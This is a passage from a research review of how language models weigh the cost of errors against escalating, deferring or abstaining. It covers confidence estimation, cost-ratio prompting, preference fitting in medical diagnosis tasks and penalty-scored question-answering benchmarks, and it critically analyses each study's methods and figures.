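DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also ran the experiment without the signal, so that each decision depended on the model's own estimate of its chances of being right. They inferred that estimate by comparing these results with the results with the signal. Suppose a model escalates 30% of cases when the signal is present and accuracy is 85%. If it also escalates 30% of some group of cases without the signal, the researchers infer that it estimates its accuracy on that group at 85%. If only 70% of its predictions in the group are right, it is overconfident by 15 points.

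By this measure the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66%. Average self-estimates ranged from 76% for Llama 3.3 70B to 97% for Mixtral 8x7B, while actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%. Qwen3.5-9B was overconfident in nearly every condition, by as much as 41 points. GPT-5-mini's self-estimates were up to 38 points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on toxic comments, though it looks well calibrated on average, with a self-estimate of 80% and an accuracy of 78%.

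The self-estimates did not predict the thresholds. Mixtral estimated its own accuracy highest, yet it was one of the two models most inclined to escalate. GPT-5-mini underestimated its accuracy in most conditions but had the lowest threshold. When Mixtral decided without a signal, its overconfidence partly offset its inclination to escalate.

The estimate assumes that removing the signal changes only what the model believes. But Yamin and colleagues found that, in medical cases, including a probability in the prompt made models more willing to commit to a diagnosis. If the signal had the same effect here, the models escalated more without it than their beliefs alone would explain. Inferring confidence from escalation would then underestimate it, so the true share of overconfident cases would be higher than 66%. The estimate can also be ambiguous when a curve rises and falls, because a single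 escalation rate can match more than one accuracy.

### Telling the model the cost ratio

The researchers next tried to get two models to use a chosen cost ratio. They added a sentence to the prompt saying that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating. At that ratio, it is best to escalate when accuracy is below 75% and to act when it is above. They then counted how often each model did so. In some runs, they also let the model reason for longer before answering.

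| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost sentence | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The baseline prompts gave no costs, so the baseline scores measure how close each model's default behavior happened to come to a cost ratio of 4, and are not error rates in the usual sense. Adding only the cost sentence barely improved Qwen's score. Reasoning alone made its predictions more accurate but also made it escalate less. With both, it gained nearly 17 points. GPT-5-mini improved with either change and gained 22 points with both. The conditions with more reasoning used only 50 cases each, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

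The implicit thresholds come from models that answered with little or no reasoning, whereas companies often deploy agents with reasoning switched on. Given these results, a company would need to measure the threshold again at the reasoning setting it plans to use.

Training worked better than prompting. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that subtract the accuracy given by the signal from 100% to get the error rate, multiply it by R and compare the result with 1. For example, at 80% accuracy and R = 4, the result is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so the model should act. They trained on three datasets and on values of R from 2 to 50. The trained model made the best choice in at least 98% of test cases for every dataset and wording, including the film ratings, which it had not seen in training.

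When the researchers removed the signal, the share of correct decisions fell to about 84%. The training had taught the model to apply the formula to a probability, but not to estimate one. The model still followed the template and did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. At a ratio of 50 this did little harm, because the threshold is 98% and almost any made-up figure leads the model to escalate. At a ratio of 4 nearly all the made-up figures led it to act, and it was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

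### Whether models can use a probability they have

You et al. isolated the arithmetic by removing the question. They told models the probability that their own answer was right, the expert's accuracy and the expert's price, and asked which choice had the higher expected score. Always choosing the same option would be right 50% of the time. The seven models were right 58.5% to 69.0% of the time, although they could nearly always pick the larger of two numbers. When the prompt also gave both expected scores, they were right 83.4% to 99.7% of the time, so most of the difficulty was in combining the numbers. These models answered with a single label and no reasoning, so the result fits the finding that Qwen3.5-9B made little use of the cost sentence until it could reason.

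Fine-tuning also helped here, cutting the average loss from poor choices on new questions by 59% to 87% in three of the models. Unexpectedly, the trained models were more likely to choose differently when the expert's accuracy and price changed in ways that cancelled out. This happened in 11% to 31% of the groups of matched conditions, compared with 5% to 10% before training. Part of the increase may come from the models responding more to the numbers, since a model that always makes the same choice is perfectly consistent.

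*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates poor estimates from poor choices using tasks with a known correct probability. The model sees a table of past cases, each with up to five yes-or-no features and an outcome, and then a new case. In one conversation it states the probability of a positive outcome. In others it labels the new case positive or negative, given the cost of each kind of mistake. Nine pairs of costs put the best threshold for a positive label at 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%.

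They call the extra expected loss from the model's choice its *regret*, and split it into two parts. *Belief loss* is the regret the model would have if it always chose the best action for its stated probability, and the *optimisation residual* is the rest. Suppose a false alarm carries a loss of 3, a missed case carries a loss of 7, and the true probability of a positive outcome is 40%. A positive label is better, because its expected loss is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, compared with 0.4 × 7 = 2.8 for a negative label. If the model states 20% and chooses negative, that is the best choice for its stated probability, so the whole regret of 1.0 is belief loss. If it states 40% and chooses negative, the whole 1.0 is optimisation residual.

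The residual can also be negative. If a model's stated probability is 20% but it chooses positive, its belief loss is 1.0, its residual is −1.0 and its regret is zero. It probably based its choice on a better estimate than the one it stated.

With at most one feature, GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning and several Gemini and Claude models at high reasoning made no errors at any threshold. GPT-5.5 without reasoning chose the wrong action often enough in these cases to have a large residual. With three features, even the models that had made no errors showed some regret. The figures below are for three features and give average regret as a percentage of the largest possible regret.

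| Model | Reasoning | Total regret | Belief loss | Optimisation residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | medium | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | none | 2.9% | 0.7% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | medium | 1.1% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | none | 6.0% | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | high | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | none | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | none | 14.9% | 1.7% | 13.1% |

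Without reasoning, the two GPT models and Qwen stated fairly good probabilities but often chose the wrong action given those probabilities. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not have this problem, so reasoning is not always necessary.

Some of the belief loss comes from the design of the task. The true probability depends on how many features a case has, but the prompt doesn't include this fact. A model can reasonably look only at past cases that match the new one exactly, which gives a slightly different estimate. On the five-feature task, when Sun and colleagues used that estimate as the standard, the regret of GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning fell from 2.1% to about zero.

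The researchers also gave GPT-5.5 the probabilities it had stated earlier, along with the costs but without the table. At medium reasoning, it chose the best action for the given probability every time. Without reasoning, it did so 87.7% of the time, barely more than when it worked from the table (87.0%). Sun and colleagues note that the model may not have fully adopted the supplied probability, but failing to weigh the costs correctly would produce the same result. Supplying the probability therefore doesn't guarantee that a model's choices reliably reveal its costs.

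Some models often have no single threshold. As the costs make a positive label harder to justify, a consistent model should switch from positive to negative only once. GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning always did. Qwen 3.6 without reasoning did so in 71% of cases with no features and only 45% of cases with five. In more than half of the five-feature cases, which were the hardest, no single probability fits its choices.

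Sun and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on the table task, a hail forecast and a set of clinical notes, rewarding accurate probabilities in one version and good decisions in another. In the hail task, rewarding accurate probabilities cut belief loss by 12.5 points but total regret by only 2.4 when the model made its decisions in separate conversations. Rewarding good decisions cut total regret by 18.4 points and belief loss by only 2.0. Rewarding accurate probabilities on half of the training examples and good decisions on the other half substantially reduced both belief loss and total regret. In the clinical task, the gains from rewarding good decisions carried over to problems with an option to defer, which was absent from training.

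Training a model by rewarding its decisions can widen the gap between the probabilities it states and how it acts. In the hail task, the trained model's choices matched its stated probabilities 12 points less often than before, although the choices were much better. Someone who inferred the model's costs from those probabilities could conclude that it was ignoring the assigned costs, even though it had learned to follow them more closely. In the clinical task, the same training raised the agreement by 18 points, so an observer can't assume the direction of the change.

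## Estimates from models' stated probabilities and decisions

When a model isn't given the probability, an observer can look for the costs that best explain both the probabilities it states and the decisions it makes. Yamin and colleagues did this in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, using the four diagnosis tasks and four models from their tests of stated beliefs. The heart disease cases came from hospital records, the diabetes cases from a US health survey, and the fever and colic cases from probability networks that clinicians specified. Each prompt described a patient in a few phrases, such as an age group and an abnormality on an electrocardiogram.

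As before, the models gave probabilities and made decisions in separate conversations, and a response that they could not decide counted as a deferral. The researchers then fitted a logit model with separate costs for a false positive (diagnosing a healthy patient as ill), a false negative (missing an illness) and a deferral.

They repeated the decisions with prompts that also gave the model its own stated probability, the true probability, or a set of costs to apply. Separately, they asked each model what the costs should be.

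The baseline question doesn't mention anyone who would take over the case, so "deferring" in this study is closer to abstaining than to escalating. A model's answer that it cannot decide may therefore not account for the use of a doctor's time.

### The range in which a model should defer

Suppose the loss is 1 for a false positive, 4 for a false negative and 0.2 for a deferral. If the probability of illness is p, the expected loss is 1 − p for diagnosing illness and 4p for diagnosing health. Deferring is better than diagnosing health when p is above 5% (4p > 0.2), and better than diagnosing illness when p is below 80% (1 − p > 0.2). The model should therefore diagnose health when p is below 5%, defer when it is between 5% and 80%, and diagnose illness when it is above 80%.

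If a false positive costs F, a missed illness M and a deferral D, this range runs from D/M to 1 − D/F. Because the two kinds of error have different costs, R has two values. For a diagnosis of illness, R is F/D = 5, and the model should be at least 80% sure of being right. For a diagnosis of health, R is M/D = 20, and it should be at least 95% sure. Yamin and colleagues report D/F and M/F, which are 0.2 and 4 here. D/F is 1/R for a diagnosis of illness, and M/F divided by D/F is R for a diagnosis of health.

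The model should never defer if deferring has a loss greater than 0.8. The hardest patients to diagnose are those with a 20% probability of illness, and even for them, either diagnosis has an expected loss of 0.8.

Two models with the same cost ratios can still behave quite differently. At a 50% probability of illness, the example costs give expected losses of 0.5 for diagnosing illness, 2 for diagnosing health and 0.2 for deferring. The researchers fix the noise parameter β at 1, so the logit formula predicts that the model defers only 52% of the time. If all three costs are ten times larger, the ratios and the 5%–80% range for deferring stay the same, but the predicted deferral rate rises to 95%. The ratios determine where a model tends to switch decisions, but how reliably it switches there depends on the size of the fitted costs.

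### Baseline decisions and the effect of a stated number

For several pairings of model and task, the model almost always deferred under the baseline prompt. In those cases, the fitted cost of a deferral was close to zero compared with the cost of a false positive. When the prompt included a probability, the models were more decisive and the fitted cost of a deferral rose.

Yamin and colleagues conclude that presenting the uncertainty explicitly changes the preferences behind the decisions. However, each prompt also ends with a sample answer to show the format, and these answers differ. The sample answer in the baseline prompt is that the model can't decide, while the one in the prompts with a probability or a set of costs is that it can. Language models tend to follow the examples they are given, so the sample answers could account for some of the deferral at baseline and some of the decisiveness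 with the other prompts. Rerunning the baseline prompt with the other sample answer would show how much.

### Ratios from a model that nearly always defers

Suppose a model defers on every patient, and its stated probabilities of illness run from 2% to 90%. The range in which it defers must then start at or below 2% and end at or above 90%. R is therefore at least 50 for a diagnosis of health and at least 10 for a diagnosis of illness, but the data give no upper limit for either. Fitted D/F values of 0.01 and 0.001, which correspond to R values of 100 and 1,000, both predict that the model defers on all these patients.

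The ratio of the two error costs is even less certain. With a deferral cost of 0.01, the model should defer on all these patients whether both errors cost 1, a missed illness costs 100 and a false positive costs 1, or the other way round. Any value of M/F from 0.01 to 100 fits the choices perfectly. If the model diagnoses a few patients, the estimate depends almost entirely on them.

Yamin and colleagues calculate confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the data and refitting the model. When every decision is a deferral, every resample also contains only deferrals, so the interval can be narrow even though the data barely constrain the ratio.

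Constant deferral could also have explanations other than a very high R. The model may have learned to avoid giving diagnoses, or may take the question to be whether the description is enough for a proper diagnosis. In either case it would defer without comparing the cost of a mistake with the cost of a deferral. Checking whether the model stops deferring when the answer is nearly certain would help to separate these explanations, but that requires patients with probabilities very close to 0% or 100%.

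### How many decisions the fitted costs explain

To measure how well the fitted costs describe a model's behaviour, the researchers calculated the best action for each patient from those costs and the stated probability, then counted how often the model had taken it. When the prompt included a probability, they used that probability and refitted the costs.

| Model | Baseline | Own probability in prompt | True probability in prompt | Costs in prompt |
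|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 86.9% | 89.8% | 77.4% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 100.0% | 99.2% | 77.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1% | 94.5% | 98.8% | 73.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 85.0% | 90.6% | 76.7% |

These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how often the model took its most common action. If a model defers on 90% of patients, someone who knows nothing about its beliefs or costs can predict 90% of its decisions by always guessing "defer". Fitted costs that also predict 90% are no better than that guess. If the three actions were equally common, always guessing the same one would be right 33% of the time, and Llama's 61% would be a real improvement. Yamin and colleagues do not report this comparison.

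In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, by Yamin and colleagues, the fitted costs matched 86.8% of baseline decisions on the diabetes task, the highest share of the four tasks, and 98.6% for GPT-5 at minimal reasoning. But diabetes was also the task where decisions depended least on the stated probability. The researchers sorted patients into five groups by stated probability and measured the smallest shift in the model's actions from one group to the next, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible shift. The average was 0.01 for diabetes and 0.12 for colic, where the fitted costs matched only 65.2% of decisions. A model that does nearly the same thing for every patient would produce both the high match and the small shift seen for diabetes.

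For GPT-5 at minimal reasoning, the match on diabetes fell from 98.6% to 72% when the prompt included the model's own probability. The model had probably begun to vary its decisions, which makes them harder to predict but more informative about its costs.

GPT-5 at high reasoning gives the best evidence that costs of this form can describe a model's decisions. When the prompt included the model's own probability, the fitted costs matched every decision in all four tasks. Always predicting its most common action would do as well only if the model never took any other action. At baseline, however, the fitted costs matched its decisions in about three quarters of cases.

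### The costs that models report

When asked for their costs directly, models gave answers that matched their decisions poorly. Costs stated for a task in general matched 24% to 58% of baseline decisions, depending on the model, and costs stated after reading about a particular patient matched 28% to 60%. Picking one of the three actions at random would match about a third, and GPT-5 at minimal reasoning did worse than that with both kinds of stated cost. All the models reported a higher cost for a missed illness, relative to a false positive, than their decisions implied.

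For GPT-5 at minimal reasoning on diabetes, the reported costs matched none of the decisions. Ordinary answers can produce this result. Suppose a model that always defers rates a missed illness at 5 and both a false positive and a deferral at 1. These costs imply that it should never defer, because deferring is worthwhile only if it costs less than 5/6.

The comparison is not fully direct, because the model is asked what the costs *should* be. In the general version, it is advising on the design of a system for diagnosing patients. A model could give sensible advice and still apply different costs itself, without misreporting anything. The question also describes a deferral as sending the patient for further testing, whereas the baseline decision prompt only asks whether the model can decide. Further testing has an obvious cost in money and delay, but saying "I can't decide" may not.

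In four of the 16 combinations of model and task, at least one set of reported costs matched more of the baseline decisions than the fitted costs did. The largest difference was for Llama on heart disease, where the costs it reported for individual patients matched 68% of decisions and the fitted costs matched 49.5%. This can happen because the fitting procedure chooses the costs that make all the choices most probable under the logit formula, and those costs may not predict the most choices correctly. For Llama overall, the fitted costs led the patient-by-patient reports by less than one percentage point, so the advantage of fitted over reported costs comes from the other three models.

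Other researchers have compared models' stated values with their choices in broader settings. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compared models' support for general principles with their decisions in specific scenarios. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) showed that the size of the gap between stated and revealed preferences depends heavily on how the questions are asked. When models could abstain from the choices meant to reveal their preferences, the correlation between the two fell to around zero or below because the models often declined to choose. Frequent deferral causes the same problem in the medical tasks, where it leaves few diagnoses to compare with the reported costs.

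### Changing the costs with an instruction

Someone deploying a model may care more about whether it will adopt the costs they specify than about its default costs. Yamin and colleagues put several sets of target costs in the prompt and estimated the costs again from the new decisions. The cost ratios usually moved towards the target, but often fell short or overshot. A minority moved away from it, which was more common for the ratio between the costs of the two errors than for the deferral ratio.

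They measured progress in doublings. If a model's deferral ratio is 0.05, a target of 0.2 is two doublings away, and a new ratio of 0.1 is halfway there. A result counted as on target if it covered between 80% and 120% of the distance, here a ratio between about 0.15 and 0.26. GPT-5 at high reasoning was the most likely to land on target, and it moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings. At minimal reasoning, it moved the wrong way in 25% of settings and was the most likely to stop short. Llama was the most likely to overshoot, and DeepSeek-R1 was the most likely to move the wrong way.

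If a model defers almost every time at baseline, its baseline ratio is poorly known, and so is the distance from that ratio to the target. The model's decisions may not distinguish a baseline of 0.01 from one of 0.001, but the first is a little over four doublings from a target of 0.2 and the second is between seven and eight. A move to a ratio of 0.1 would cover 77% of the distance from the first baseline and 87% from the second, and the cut-off lies between these two percentages.

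The researchers also tested whether the fitted costs could predict how much an instruction would help. Suppose a model states a 60% probability of illness for each of 100 patients and defers on all of them, and 60 are ill. The target costs are 1 point for either error and 0.6 points for a deferral, so the model loses 60 points. A model that fully adopted the target costs would diagnose illness in everyone and lose 40 points, one for each healthy patient, so the predicted reduction in loss is a third. If the real model diagnoses illness in only half the patients, 20 of whom are healthy, it loses 20 points on them and 30 on the deferrals, for a total of 50, so the actual reduction is a sixth.

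Yamin and colleagues calculated both reductions across models, tasks and target costs, and did the same for prompts that supplied the true probability. They made each prediction in two ways.

| Added to the prompt | Costs used for the prediction | Correlation with the realised gain |
|---|---|---|
| Target costs | The target costs | .56 |
| Target costs | Costs fitted to the new decisions | .91 |
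| True probability | Costs fitted to the baseline decisions | −.26 |
| True probability | Costs fitted to the new decisions | .75 |

The .91 correlation measures fit, not forecasting, because it uses costs fitted to the same decisions whose losses it predicts. If the instruction leads a model to diagnose illness in every patient, the fit will find costs that make this the best policy, and the "prediction" will reproduce the resulting loss. A high correlation shows that three costs can summarise the new decisions well, but someone choosing whether to use the instruction would not have those costs until after the model had acted on it. The .75 has the same limitation.

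The forecast uses information available beforehand and is moderately useful. Its correlation with realised gains is .56, so it accounts for about 31% of their variation. Some of that may reflect how bad the baseline decisions were under the target costs, since a model that defers on everyone has a lot of room to improve when the cost of deferring is high.

The predicted gains assumed that a better probability would change what a model believed but not its costs. They correlated slightly negatively with the actual gains (−.26), so that assumption does not describe how the models' decisions changed when they were shown the number. An engineer could not have used the baseline ratios to predict how the models would behave with a risk score in the prompt, which is how a hospital might well deploy them.

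### Errors in the stated probabilities

The fitted ratios are fairly robust to random error in the stated probabilities. Besides adding artificial noise, Yamin and colleagues averaged five statements of each probability and fitted the costs again, which changed either ratio by a median of less than 2%. They also asked for the probabilities with a set of costs in the prompt. This changed Llama's estimates the most, with a median shift of 0.59 in its M/F ratio, compared with 0.12 to 0.20 for the other models. For three of the four models, the probabilities stated with costs in the prompt also captured less of the information in the model's decisions, so they used the probabilities stated without them.

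A consistent gap between the stated probability and the one the model acts on is more serious. Suppose the model with costs of 1, 4 and 0.2 acts on a probability three percentage points higher than the one it states. It should defer between 5% and 80%, but it defers when its stated probability is between 2% and 77%. Reading the costs from those two points gives D/M = 0.02 and D/F = 0.23, so M/F, the relative weight on missed illness, appears to be 11.5 instead of 4. R for a diagnosis of illness changes only from 5 to 4.3. Averaging repeated statements would not remove the gap, because it is the same each time.

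The fit also assumes that deferring costs the same for every patient. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), a study of environmental AI, uses a rule in which the cost of deferring includes the reviewer's own mistakes. Suppose a review costs 0.05 and the reviewer is right 95% of the time, with errors costing 1 and 4 as before. The expected cost of deferring is then 0.05 + 0.05 × [4p + (1 − p)], which rises from 0.10 when the patient is certainly healthy to 0.25 when the patient is certainly ill. A model that allowed for this should defer when the probability of illness is between about 2.6% and 78%. An observer who assumed a constant deferral cost would infer from those thresholds that M/F is about 8, when it is actually 4.

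### Separating noise from preference

A plain logit also treats every departure from the best option as the same kind of noise. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) estimate several kinds of departure alongside the preferences. They had three open models play three games with a scripted partner, in which choices affected both players' money and an environmental outcome. In one game, each player receives ten tokens a round and decides how many to contribute. Each contributed token returns less than a token to the giver but also pays the partner. A low contribution could mean that the model gives little weight to its partner's payoff, or that it plans only one round ahead.

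Their *Preference-Behavior Model* gives weights to the player's own money, the partner's money, inequality and the environment. It also has five parameters for how the player turns those weights into choices. Three concern play over several rounds: how heavily the player discounts the future, how often it considers only the current round, and how strongly it tends to repeat its last move. The fourth sets how closely choices follow the calculated values, as β does in the logit. The fifth is a *lapse rate*, the share of choices the player makes at random.

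Lapses could matter in the diagnosis tasks. Suppose a model picks one of the three actions at random for 15% of patients. It will then diagnose about 5% of the almost certainly ill patients as healthy. A plain logit can fit those decisions only by lowering the estimated cost of a missed illness or raising the estimated noise in all the model's choices. With a lapse rate, the fit can attribute them to chance and estimate the costs from the remaining decisions. Abels and colleagues already use a reduced version, with only the logit rule and the lapse rate, for single decisions with no later rounds. It would need little change to handle a choice between diagnosing and deferring.

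Their experiment also gathered better evidence about noise. The models played 100 scenarios ten times each and another 400 once. Repetition helps distinguish two explanations for, say, a 60% deferral rate among patients with the same stated probability. The model may defer on each patient in about 60% of runs, which is noise. Or it may always defer on 60% of the patients and never on the others, which means it is responding to something its stated probability leaves out.

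To check the estimates, the researchers fitted their model to some scenarios and used it to predict choices in others. Estimating preferences and behaviour together predicted those choices better than assuming the language models had the preferences assigned in the prompt. It also did better on most measures than estimating preferences while assuming a player that plans perfectly and hardly ever errs. When fitted to one game, their model usually predicted choices in another at least as accurately as a perfect planner with the assigned preferences. Yamin and colleagues' consistency scores, by contrast, are calculated from the same decisions used to fit the costs.

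Even with a better account of noise, the preferences were less stable than the predictions, and no single set of weights held in every setting. When told to care only about the environment, the models gave it an average weight of 0.99 in one game and 0.42 in another. With no assigned preferences, they valued their partner's money about as much as their own in simple one-off choices but gave it almost no weight in the games.

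Abels and colleagues acknowledge that joint estimation "does not establish a unique separation" between preferences and decision-making. Where the data are ambiguous, their starting assumptions push the estimates towards explanations in which the player follows its preferences closely. The games also avoid the hardest part of the medical problem, because the prompt states how the player's partner will behave and how likely any loss is. The researchers therefore know most of the probabilities that a sensible player would use. With patients, the observer still has to rely on the probabilities the model states, even after adding lapse rates or repeated cases.

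## Experiments that state the penalty for a wrong answer

If a model applies the penalty stated in its prompt, raising that penalty must make it abstain more. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns nothing. The model should then answer only when its confidence is above 50% if a wrong answer loses 1 point, and above 90% if it loses 9. A model that is 70% sure should answer under the first penalty and abstain under the second. Every question it answers at the higher penalty should be one it also answers at the lower. If the questions vary in difficulty and its abstention rate stays flat as the penalty rises, the model is probably not acting on the stated penalty.

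The exception is a model that is extremely confident. If it assigns 99.5% confidence to every answer, it should answer every question under both penalties, so experimenters need to know a model's confidence before they can interpret an abstention rate that doesn't change with the penalty. A rise in abstention can also mislead, because a large number in the prompt might make a model abstain more often even if it doesn't compare its confidence with a threshold.

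### Early results from 2024 models

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, gave models four-option multiple-choice questions, stated the points for each outcome, and told the models to score as high as possible. Abstaining always scored zero. The table shows how often three models abstained on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The threshold is the penalty divided by the sum of the penalty and the reward.

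| Points if right | Points if wrong | Threshold | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 100% | 7% | 42% | 6% |
| 1 | −8 | 89% | 6% | 22% | 5% |
| 1 | −4 | 80% | 4% | 16% | 4% |
| 4 | −1 | 20% | 4% | 6% | 5% |
| 8 | −1 | 11% | 3% | 6% | 3% |
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 2% |

The points had some effect, most clearly on Claude. But in the first row, where answering could only lose points, the models still answered most questions. With an 8-point penalty, GPT-4o abstained on 6%, although it was right on only about half of the questions. In the last three rows, even a blind guess gains points on average, yet the models still sometimes abstained.

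Wu and colleagues then replaced the question with a gamble in which one of four boxes holds a prize and the model may open a box or decline. The chance of success is clearly 25%, so the model needs neither knowledge nor an estimate of its own reliability. The same models declined 93% to 100% of the time under the three harsher scoring rules and at most 8% of the time under the three milder ones.

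For a later version of *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, the researchers read 100 outputs from each task. The models calculated an expected score in 95 of the outputs on gambles but in only 4 of those on questions, all 4 correctly. The other 96 question outputs relied on a looser judgement, which could also err towards caution. In one example with an 8-point penalty, a model put its confidence at 95% but decided that the possible loss outweighed the gain. At that confidence, answering would have earned 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55 points on average.

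Using separate calls for the answer, the confidence and the decision raised the average score of six models on GPQA with the 8-point penalty from −3.47 to −1.31. Listing the same steps in a single prompt gave −3.43. Two early reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, also did much better with separate calls. But a model that abstained on every question would have scored 0, so the six models were still answering too often. Some of the remaining loss came from poor confidence estimates. Calibration improved when the confidence step showed the model only the letter of its answer, without the reasoning, and the final score improved in 10 of 12 comparisons.

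### Penalties of up to 100 points

Ten newer models, most of them from 2025, responded even less to the penalty. In Wang and colleagues' RiskEval test, they kept answering almost every question however high the penalty rose. Their stated confidence also stayed nearly constant, which is what should happen if it reflects only what the model knows.

Wang and colleagues also recalculated each model's score after discarding every answer whose stated confidence was below the threshold for the penalty. The figures below are for Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a very hard set of expert questions, with penalties of 10 points or more. The researchers divided each score by 1 + L, so abstaining on every question scores 0 and getting every question wrong scores close to −1. The calibration gap is the average difference between stated confidence and accuracy.

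| Model | Average stated confidence | Calibration gap | Score | Score with outside threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 50 points | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 73 points | −0.78 | −0.46 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 58 points | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 48 points | −0.69 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 76% | 47 points | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-Next, thinking | 94% | 82 points | −0.79 | −0.37 |

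GPT-5-nano's stated confidence averaged 51%, but a 10-point penalty justifies answering only at about 91% or higher. Given its stated confidence, it should have abstained nearly every time, so overconfidence can't explain why it answered. By contrast, Qwen3-Next's stated confidence was often high enough to justify answering even at these penalties, and applying the threshold from outside removed only about half of its loss. The other half comes from confidence that was far too high, because a calibrated model that follows the threshold can't expect to score below zero. Overconfidence accounts for about 60% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's loss.

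All ten models scored below zero even with the outside threshold (GPT-5-nano's score was −0.004 before rounding). The gains therefore came from answering less, and selecting answers by stated confidence did not yield enough reliable ones for any model to beat the zero it would have scored by never answering. On the easier GPQA questions, Gemini 3 Flash had a calibration gap of only 6 points, and the outside threshold added 0.02 to its score across all the penalties.

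The prompt may have encouraged answering, because the scoring rule was followed by an instruction to "Provide your best answer in your own words" and to state a confidence level. A second version added an instruction to abstain when not confident enough. This addition changed almost nothing, but the second version kept the request for a best answer.

These results undermine measuring a model's bias by varying the stakes, because that method assumes the model adopts the stated costs. If it did, a model that answered every question at a penalty of 100 would have to be at least 99% sure of each answer. GPT-5-nano answered every question at that penalty, but its stated confidence averaged 51%.

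### Writing the threshold into the question

Ordinary tests give the same score, zero, for a wrong answer and for "I don't know", so a model maximises its score by always guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai and three co-authors, argues that this is one reason models keep inventing facts. It proposes adding a sentence to each question that tells the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some level t, and that a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points. (For a 75% threshold the preprint prints a penalty of 2 points, a slip for 3.)

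Earlier tests penalised errors without telling the model. A small hidden penalty favours bold models and a large one favours cautious models, so the ranking depends partly on an undisclosed number. If the question states the penalty, one model can score best at every level by adjusting how readily it answers. The exact levels then matter less, and a tester could pick them at random.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, express the penalty as an equivalent credit of t points for abstaining. They call a model's ability to do well across thresholds *controllable abstention*. For example, on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had slightly lower accuracy than the older o4-mini because it often abstained. o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. When the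 prompt stated the scoring rule, GPT-5-mini became the more accurate of the two.

Kalai and colleagues also gave the stated rule to four leading models of late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. According to Moon's summary, all four abstained more as the threshold rose, but still too rarely at 75% and 90%, where they all scored below a model that always abstains.

Moon tested the same rule on 12 small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from three stages of training in each of four families. Half the prompts also contained the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows the percentage of 500 factual questions on which the models abstained, with some larger models for comparison.

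| Model | No rule | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | Line, no rule | Line, 50% threshold | Line, 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 small versions | 4 | 24 | 19 | 54 | 93 | 92 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 9 | 66 | 66 | 57 | 79 | 80 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7 | 19 | 19 | 42 | 63 | 66 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 6 | 17 | 14 | 18 | 38 | 41 |

At a threshold of 75%, the extra line raised the small models' average abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 points. Without the line, the same increase lowered it by 5.5 points, although the rule requires abstention to rise with the threshold.

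A model that already abstains on 93% of questions can't abstain much more often, and if it had low confidence in nearly all of its answers, it would be right to abstain at every threshold. OLMo 3 7B abstained on 483 of the 500 questions at the 50% threshold, and when Moon made it answer those 483, it got 32% right. But this explanation doesn't fit Phi-4 or Qwen3-14B, which could have abstained much more often but changed their abstention rates by only about 3 points.

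Without the extra line, the small models declined some questions at one threshold and then answered them at a stricter one. These reversals occurred on an average of 13.5% of questions and reached 40% in one version. A model that followed the rule with fixed beliefs would never reverse in this way, though Moon notes that the stated threshold might itself change what a model believes.

Other changes of wording also affected abstention more than the threshold did. With the threshold at 75%, abstention was 24% when the rule was stated as point penalties, 35% and 10% under two paraphrases, and 9% when the prompt asked for a short reply. Simply permitting the reply "I don't know", with no threshold, gave 55%. The extra line both names abstention as a reply and restricts the format. Since restricting the format alone lowered abstention, naming the option probably accounts for most of the line's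 effect.

### Giving the model the probability too

A model can't apply the threshold unless it can estimate its chance of being right. Moon therefore showed each model its own answer, stated the probability that the answer was correct, added the rule and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. If the stated probability was 80%, the model should answer at a 50% threshold and abstain at 90%. Moon measured how far the models' readiness to answer fell between those thresholds, and subtracted any fall in cases where the rule called for no change. A model would score 1 if it followed the rule exactly and 0 if it ignored the threshold. The 12 small versions averaged 0.037.

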